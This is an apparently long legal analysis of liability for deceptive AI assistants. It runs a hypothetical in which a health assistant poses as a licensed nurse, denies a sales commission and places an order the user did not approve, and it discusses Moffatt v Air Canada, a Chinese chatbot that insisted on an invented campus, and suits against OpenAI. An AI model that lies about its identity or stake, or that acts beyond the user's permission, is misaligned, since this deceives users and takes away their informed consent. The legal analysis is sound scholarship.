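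A teenager can know that he is talking to software and still lack the maturity to consent to an intense relationship with it, so this knowledge may not be enough to make a child's consent valid. In the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT became their teenage son's main companion and reinforced his suicidal thoughts before his death. Narwane and colleagues discuss the case as an example of banal harm and note that children are less able to resist such influence.

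### The rules now in force

California's oldest bot law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

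SB 1001 could cover Mara's supplement if the operator wrote the human persona to increase sales. It wouldn't apply if the assistant used the persona only to get her records, or if the model invented it unprompted, because then nobody intended to mislead her. Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that deceived users can't sue under the law themselves, though they might try a claim under the state's unfair competition law.

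AB 410, a bill to widen SB 1001, stalled in committee in August 2025. According to a summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, it would have required bots to disclose at first contact what they were and to answer questions about their identity truthfully. In September 2026, California enacted a separate law on customer service chatbots, *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Most of its duties have applied since January 2026. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not. The operator must always disclose this to users it knows are minors and, by default, remind them at least every three hours. The law excludes bots used only for customer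 service, video game characters that only discuss the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

The notice rule in SB 243 applies regardless of the operator's intentions, so a chatbot's invented claim to be human could count against the operator. Mara's operator would probably argue that the law doesn't cover a health assistant because it isn't a companion chatbot. SB 243 also doesn't expressly require a chatbot to answer truthfully when a user asks what it is, although a false answer would make it harder to call the notice clear.

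Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies that market an AI system under their own name must design it so that people learn by their first interaction that they are dealing with AI. This duty would usually cover an operator like Mara's, even if another company built the model. A separate duty to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content has applied to older systems since 2 December, but these marks don't inform someone in a chat because only software can detect them.

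| Rule | When it applies | What a deceived user can do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1001 | Someone uses a bot to mislead people about its identity for a sale or a vote | No direct right to sue |
| SB 243 | A reasonable person would mistake a companion chatbot for a human, or the operator knows the user is a minor | Sue if injured, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Article 50(1) | AI interacts directly with people and this isn't obvious | Complain to a national authority, which can impose fines |

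All three rules concern whether the user knows she is dealing with AI. None of them stops Mara's assistant from claiming a nursing licence, denying the operator's commission or promising to do only what she has approved. The guidelines on Article 50 go slightly further for agents, which should disclose whom they are acting for and remind the user that they are AI when asking for authorisation or reporting back. Even if the pharmacist learned that the software was acting for Mara, she wouldn't learn that the pharmacy was paying the operator, and the report she received could still be false.

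An operator could therefore satisfy all three rules while the other falsehoods continued. The European Commission acknowledges that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system otherwise lawful, and EU consumer law separately prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. Mara would have to rely on such rules to complain about the licence or the commission, no matter how clearly the app had labelled its assistant as AI.

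## Who is liable and what must be proved

If Mara's consent was invalid, she may be able to sue without proving that anyone was careless. A person who touches her or enters her house without valid consent commits battery or trespass, and a court can award at least nominal damages even if she was not harmed. If her consent was valid despite the lie, she needs a different claim, and for most of those she must prove fault, loss or both.

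### Battery, trespass and privacy

To win a battery claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intended to make contact with her, that the contact was harmful or offensive, and that she had not validly consented. The defendant need not have wanted to hurt her. If she agreed because of a mistake, section 892B of the Restatement also requires her to show that he knew about the mistake or caused it by a misrepresentation. She would normally sue the person who touched her, or that person's employer, and could recover damages for the indignity as well as any injury.

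An assistant doesn't touch the user when it gives advice, but a person can commit battery without touching the victim directly, for example by poisoning their food. Mara could therefore argue that an operator committed battery if it knowingly let her take a dangerous dose. This would be a new use of the tort, and she would have to prove that the operator knew the dose was dangerous.

Trespass protects land in a similar way. The woman who texted her door code to software posing as her brother could sue whoever used it to get in, even if they took nothing. A trespass claim is harder to make over Mara's medical records, because nobody enters her home to read them and American courts usually require some damage before interference with a computer counts as trespass. Her better claim is intrusion, a privacy tort that covers deliberate prying into someone's private affairs in a way a reasonable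 person would find highly offensive. Valid consent would defeat that claim, so the outcome could depend on whether the lie about the nursing licence invalidated hers. If she won, she could recover for distress even if nobody had misused the records.

### Deceit

To establish deceit, which American lawyers usually call fraud, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth (scienter) and intended her to rely on it, and that she justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss. The claim doesn't depend on whether her consent was valid.

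If the operator wrote "You are Anna, a registered nurse" into the assistant's instructions, the operator would be the obvious defendant, and Mara can use the instructions to prove scienter, meaning that the operator knew the claim was false. She could recover the losses the lie caused, and many American courts can add punitive damages. But even if the lie was blatant, she may have no loss to recover if the supplement was worth what she paid and did her no harm.

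### Moffatt v Air Canada

A careless falsehood can also lead to liability through the tort of negligent misrepresentation. The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt telephoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that they discussed when to apply.

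Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
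2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

The duty came from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

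The tribunal member found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so there was little evidence to weigh against the wrong answer. He also found that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot reasonably, because customers had no reason to think one part of the site more trustworthy than another, or to check one against the other. Moffatt would not have paid full price to fly at such short notice.

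The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what it calculated Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare, including taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The fares itemised in the decision give a difference of $670.88, so addition errors cost Moffatt $20.

Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put people where they would have been without the false statement, not to give them the deal it described. In this case both approaches led to about the same amount, because Moffatt could have asked for the discount before flying if the chatbot had given the right answer.

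The decision doesn't bind other courts. National, a magazine for Canadian lawyers, remarked that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably wouldn't come from small claims court. Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, saw the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It still supports the two points that matter most to Mara, that a business can't disown its chatbot's statements and that customers can reasonably believe what the chatbot tells them about the business's services. Rivers did not have to decide whether anyone at Air Canada knew the answer was wrong, because negligence doesn't require that knowledge.

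### Rulings since Moffatt

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court similarly treated a post by xAI's chatbot Grok as the company's own statement. It ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating the post's false claim about a campaign group's funding.

A Chinese court was much more lenient around the start of 2026. According to the news site Sixth Tone, in June 2025 a man named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, it insisted that the campus existed. After he produced evidence, it offered to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost.

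The court held that the AI system has no legal personality, and the law firm Gowling WLG reports that the system's offer of compensation did not count as the company's. CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* explains that the judges treated the AI's output as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault and concrete damage. The lawyers Song and Wang add that the company had met its duty of care by using the industry's usual accuracy measures and warning users about errors. Neither side appealed.

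In May 2025 a Georgia court had reached a comparable result, ruling for OpenAI in a defamation suit that radio host Mark Walters filed in 2023. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement, but the journalist didn't believe it. The judge rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it ran a system it knew could make mistakes.

These decisions conflict less than they seem to. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own refund policy to a customer who then spent money. Liang and Walters complained about general-purpose systems' errors on facts unrelated to the companies running them, and neither could show that the error had caused him any loss. The decisions are harder to reconcile on what counts as carelessness. Rivers inferred it largely from the wrong answer, while the court in Hangzhou asked whether the company had done what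 others in the industry do. That test can be too lenient when the whole industry is careless.

The false nurse in Mara's case is closer to Air Canada's chatbot, because the operator is misdescribing its own service. A wrong answer about her dose is closer to the errors in the Hangzhou and Georgia cases, except that it could injure her.

### Cancelling the contract

If Mara wants her money back for the supplement, cancelling the contract is usually simpler than suing for deceit, because she doesn't have to prove anyone's state of mind if the falsehood was material. The defendant is the other party to the contract, which may be the supplement company rather than the operator.

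If she cancels the sale, she returns the bottle and gets her money back. If she has used half of it, a court may deduct something for what she consumed. She must act reasonably soon after discovering the truth, because someone who keeps reordering a product has probably accepted the sale. Cancellation does not compensate her for an injury.

### Consumer-protection laws and the suits against OpenAI

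American states prohibit deceptive trade practices. The usual test is whether a statement or omission would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the decision. Many of these laws don't require intent. A private plaintiff generally has to show that the practice caused her a loss, but a state attorney general often doesn't. The defendant is the business responsible for the practice, and courts can order refunds, penalties and changes in its conduct. In some states consumers can also recover extra damages and legal fees, without which few lawyers would take a case over a small purchase.

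On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under a range of state laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states coordinated their complaints, but each filed in its own courts.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They also accuse the company of falsely presenting it as generally "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and failure to discourage suicide and violence. The states separately accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT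 Harms Teens* (2026).

The states have largely avoided the problem of what a model can know by mainly targeting what OpenAI's staff said about ChatGPT. A court can use its usual methods to investigate what those people knew. This makes the cases easier to bring but less relevant to someone like Mara, whose complaint is about sentences a model generated.

Florida's suit, filed in June, combines more kinds of claim. PPC Land counts ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that Florida wants the court to bar OpenAI from using children's data without notice and parental consent.

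None of these courts needs to decide whether a particular adult validly consented. A state could win penalties even if most users had known ChatGPT's limits, and a deceived user might receive nothing from the judgment.

### Product liability

In a product liability claim, the plaintiff must prove that a product was defective, that the defect existed when the product left the defendant's control, and that the defect injured her or damaged her property. She doesn't have to prove carelessness if the defect arose in manufacturing, but if the design was defective, many American courts require her to show that a safer design was feasible. That raises many of the same questions as whether the defendant took reasonable care. The likely defendants are the developer and, if it supplied the finished app, the operator.

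It is unclear whether bad advice can be a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court treated aeronautical charts differently because pilots use them more like a compass than a book.

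A health assistant resembles both. Its explanation of high blood pressure is like an encyclopedia passage, while the dose it calculates from Mara's weight is more like an instrument reading. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over alleged design defects in its app after her son's suicide, but not over the ideas the app expressed. On that approach, Mara might argue that an app has a design defect if it claims to be licensed when a patient asks, whatever the quality of its advice.

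The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. An injured user can sue the maker of the finished app and, if the model itself was defective, its developer.

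The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover an invasion of privacy or a wasted payment on its own. Mara could use the directive if the false nurse gave her a dose that put her in hospital, but not if the lie only persuaded her to share her records. The preamble also states that information is not a product, so companies may argue that a wrong answer is bad information from software that works as designed.

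### When nobody knew the statement was false

Suppose again that the model, against the operator's instructions, claims to hold a licence, and that no employee has seen the claim. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its staff know, so a company can be liable for a salesman's lie because the salesman knew the truth. In Mara's case there is no such employee, so a claim for deceit may fail even though the statement was plainly false. Lawyers and legislators have four main answers to this problem.

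The tribunal in *Moffatt* attributed the AI's output to its operator. The operator chose the model, profits from it and can test it, while the user often doesn't know which company built it. The rule also keeps businesses from gaining a legal advantage by replacing staff with software. But it settles only who made the statement, and deceit also requires knowledge that the statement was false.

A court could fill the gap by asking what a human employee would have known. A nurse's receptionist who invented a licence number, for example, would be lying. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses a similar method, the "Fictive Approach", which judges an AI's actions as if a human had performed them, but objects that AI agents may think and act very differently from people. A person who states a false licence number almost always knows it is false, but a model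 may produce one because, in text, a licence number usually follows a request for one. The method therefore seems reasonable for deciding whether a statement was misleading, but not for awarding punitive damages, which are meant for deliberate wrongdoing.

**Courts could infer recklessness from known error rates.** A speaker is reckless if he asserts something without believing it or without caring whether it is true. An operator might be reckless if it knows its assistant gets many doses wrong and advertises it as accurate anyway. This approach has the advantage of needing no new rule in fraud law, since test results and logs are ordinary evidence.

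The weakness in this argument is that someone can know that some answers will be wrong without knowing that a particular answer is wrong. A weather forecaster who knows that one forecast in ten will be wrong isn't lying when one fails. The Georgia judge refused to infer even negligence from a general tendency to make mistakes, so the argument could be hard to win.

The case for recklessness is much stronger when the assistant claims to be a nurse, as it did to Mara. The assistant has never held a licence, so the claim is always false, and an operator that sees it in the logs knows that. If the operator leaves the assistant running unchanged, a court could fairly find recklessness. But a rule that depends on what operators have seen in their logs would reward those that never look. Courts could deal with this by treating a deliberate decision not to test as evidence of recklessness, and by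 giving operators credit for errors they find and promptly fix.

One option is to **drop the requirement of intent**, as contract law and many consumer statutes already do. This suits the user's position, because a false statement misleads her equally whether or not anyone planned it. The main worry is that operators would withhold useful advice. An operator that must pay for every honest error about medicines may have the assistant answer all such questions with "ask your doctor". Users would then lose many correct answers, and nobody would sue the operator for withholding them.

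In the United States, removing the requirement to prove fault also raises free-speech problems. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that states can't impose liability for defamation without some fault, partly because publishers would otherwise avoid true statements to be safe. But the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, such as a seller's false claim about its goods. At an early stage of the Character.AI case, the judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Other courts may disagree, since users have an interest in receiving information even if a model has no right to speak.

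These objections are much weaker against liability for what an assistant says about itself. An operator can find out whether its assistant has a licence or earns a commission far more easily than it can check every statement about medicine. Banning false answers to those questions would not deprive users of useful advice. The best rule is probably to drop the requirement to prove intent for statements about the service, and to require proof of carelessness for advice about the world. All four of Mara's falsehoods are about the service.

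Supporters of **strict liability for developers** argue that developers are in the best position to make models safer, and that injured people shouldn't have to investigate how a model went wrong. The Institute for Law & AI responds to concerns about innovation by saying that strict liability only makes developers pay for harm they cause. But developers may not collect most of the benefit they create, which weakens this reply. A user might pay $20 a month for a chatbot that saves her life by telling her that her headache is an emergency, while the developer would bear the full cost of a fatal mistake. Developers might then restrict medical advice that does more good than harm. They also don't control what personas operators write.

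### Proposed American laws

Most current proposals for strict liability wouldn't help a deceived user. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Mara's assistant hacked a pharmacy, the pharmacy would be a third party, but Mara probably wouldn't be, because she agreed to use the assistant. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

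The draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bipartisan Senate bill would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm but exempt operators and users. That bill would not cover a lie that sold one bottle of supplements, because the harm would be far too small.

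The AI LEAD Act would be more useful to Mara. The version published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines harm to include financial injury, emotional distress and some distortions of a person's behaviour, which goes well beyond ordinary product liability. The bill's findings, as published by Congress, describe it as working "without implicating expressive speech". A developer could still raise a First Amendment defence, because courts, not legislators, decide what the amendment protects.

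The RISE Act, proposed in 2025, took the opposite approach and offered developers protection from some lawsuits if they disclosed more about their models. VentureBeat reported that doctors and lawyers using AI would remain liable to their clients, and that the protection would not cover non-professional use, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The Act therefore wouldn't have protected the developer of a consumer app like Mara's.

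### Partial reliance

A deceived person often has several reasons for a decision. Mara might buy the supplement partly because the assistant denied having a stake and partly because her sister takes it.

A deceit claim can succeed even if the lie was only one of the user's reasons for acting. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an investor lent money to a company partly because its directors had lied about how they would use it, and partly because of his own mistake about the security for the loan. The English Court of Appeal let him recover. American courts similarly ask whether the lie was a substantial factor in the decision, and the same is broadly true of cancelling a contract. In the Alazawi prosecution, it was enough for the jury that the parents had consented "in part" because of the lie.

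Negligence usually has a stricter test than deceit for whether the statement changed what the person did. Moffatt succeeded partly because the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have taken the flights at full price. The stricter rule for negligence makes sense because a liar has less right than a careless speaker to argue that the listener might have acted the same way anyway.

Mara must also connect her decision to the loss. Suppose she bought the supplement because of the lie about commission, and a contaminated batch gave her a rash. The lie led to the purchase but had nothing to do with the contamination, so most American courts would leave her to seek compensation for the rash from the manufacturer.

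Evidence about other customers can support Mara's case but rarely settles it. The sales-call experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that most people who bought from an undisclosed chatbot would have refused a disclosed one, but it doesn't show which people. Mara's own messages are better evidence. If she asked whether the nurse was real just before connecting her records, a court could readily infer that the answer mattered to her.

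### What a contract can exclude

Operators often use their terms of service to limit what users can recover. These terms usually can't protect a company from liability for its own fraud, but courts are more willing to enforce limits on liability for carelessness, at least when only money is at stake. In Britain, a business can't exclude liability to consumers for negligently causing death or injury. The EU directive overrides contract terms that limit liability for defective products.

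Air Canada tried to rely on its terms, known as a tariff, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. In an email discussion among legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Low (2024) wondered whether the missing term was an entire agreement clause, which confines a deal to its written terms, and whether such a clause would bind a consumer. Because the tribunal never saw the term, its decision is no authority on whether a well-drafted clause would have worked.

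In America, an arbitration clause may matter more than a limit on damages, because it moves the dispute from a court to a private arbitrator and often prevents users from suing as a group. Under a 1967 Supreme Court decision, a person who claims that fraud induced the whole contract must normally take that claim to the arbitrator. But a court decides whether any contract existed, so the distinction between void and voidable agreements can determine who hears the case. Someone who tapped "agree" on what she thought was an appointment form has a better chance of reaching a court than someone who knew she was joining a health app and believed a lie about its nurses.

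### Developer, operator or user

Responsibility often depends on who wrote the false persona. If the operator told the model to pose as a nurse, the operator is the obvious defendant for the lie. The developer might share liability if it knew what the operator was doing and helped, or if its model was otherwise defective.

If the model ignored an instruction not to claim qualifications, Mara can still hold the operator to its assistant's statement when she seeks cancellation or claims negligence. The operator may then try to recover its losses from the developer. Their contract often determines whether it can, and a small operator may have had to accept terms that leave it bearing the whole loss. This is a reason to let injured users sue developers directly for defects in the model, as the EU directive does. American law is less settled. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens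 Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that there are few precedents on who must pay when a model causes harm, partly because both the developer and the deployer shape its behaviour.

A user who wrote the persona herself can hardly claim that it deceived her, at least until she has clearly stopped role-playing. If she publishes the character intending to fool people, a stranger who believes it could have a claim against her, but she may have no money and may be impossible to find.

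The platform would probably argue that it merely hosted someone else's character. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. That argument works well for a character's name and description if a user wrote them, but it is much less convincing for an invented licence number, because the platform's own model wrote the number. In Pennsylvania's suit over the false psychiatrist, the software produced the most damaging answer during the conversation.

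### Mara's possible claims

Mara can combine several of these claims, though she can't recover twice for the same loss. The table is based on American law except where it mentions the EU.

| What happened | Claim | What she would have to prove | Likely defendant | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator read her records after the assistant posed as a licensed nurse | Intrusion on privacy | Deliberate access without valid consent, and that it was highly offensive | Operator | Damages, including for distress |
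| She bought the supplement after the assistant denied having a stake | Cancellation | A material or fraudulent falsehood that helped persuade her, and that the seller must answer for it | Seller | The price, in return for the bottle |
| The same purchase | Consumer protection | A practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and usually a loss | Operator | A refund, and in some states extra damages and legal fees |
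| She lost money because of a falsehood the operator wrote or knew about | Deceit | Knowledge or recklessness, intent that she rely on it, justified reliance and loss | Operator | Damages, sometimes punitive |
| Bad advice about the dose injured her | Negligent misrepresentation | Carelessness, reasonable reliance and injury from the dose | Operator, perhaps the developer | Damages for the injury |
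| The same injury | Product liability | A defect that caused the injury, and in America that the assistant counts as a product | Developer or operator | Damages for the injury, with easier proof in the EU |
| The operator knew the dose was dangerous and let her take it | Battery, on a new argument | What the operator knew, and that it used her own act to harm her | Operator | Damages, sometimes punitive |
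| The assistant placed an order she had not approved | Recovery of an unauthorised payment | That the order exceeded her permission and that she did not later approve it | Operator, or the pharmacy if it should have noticed | Her money back |
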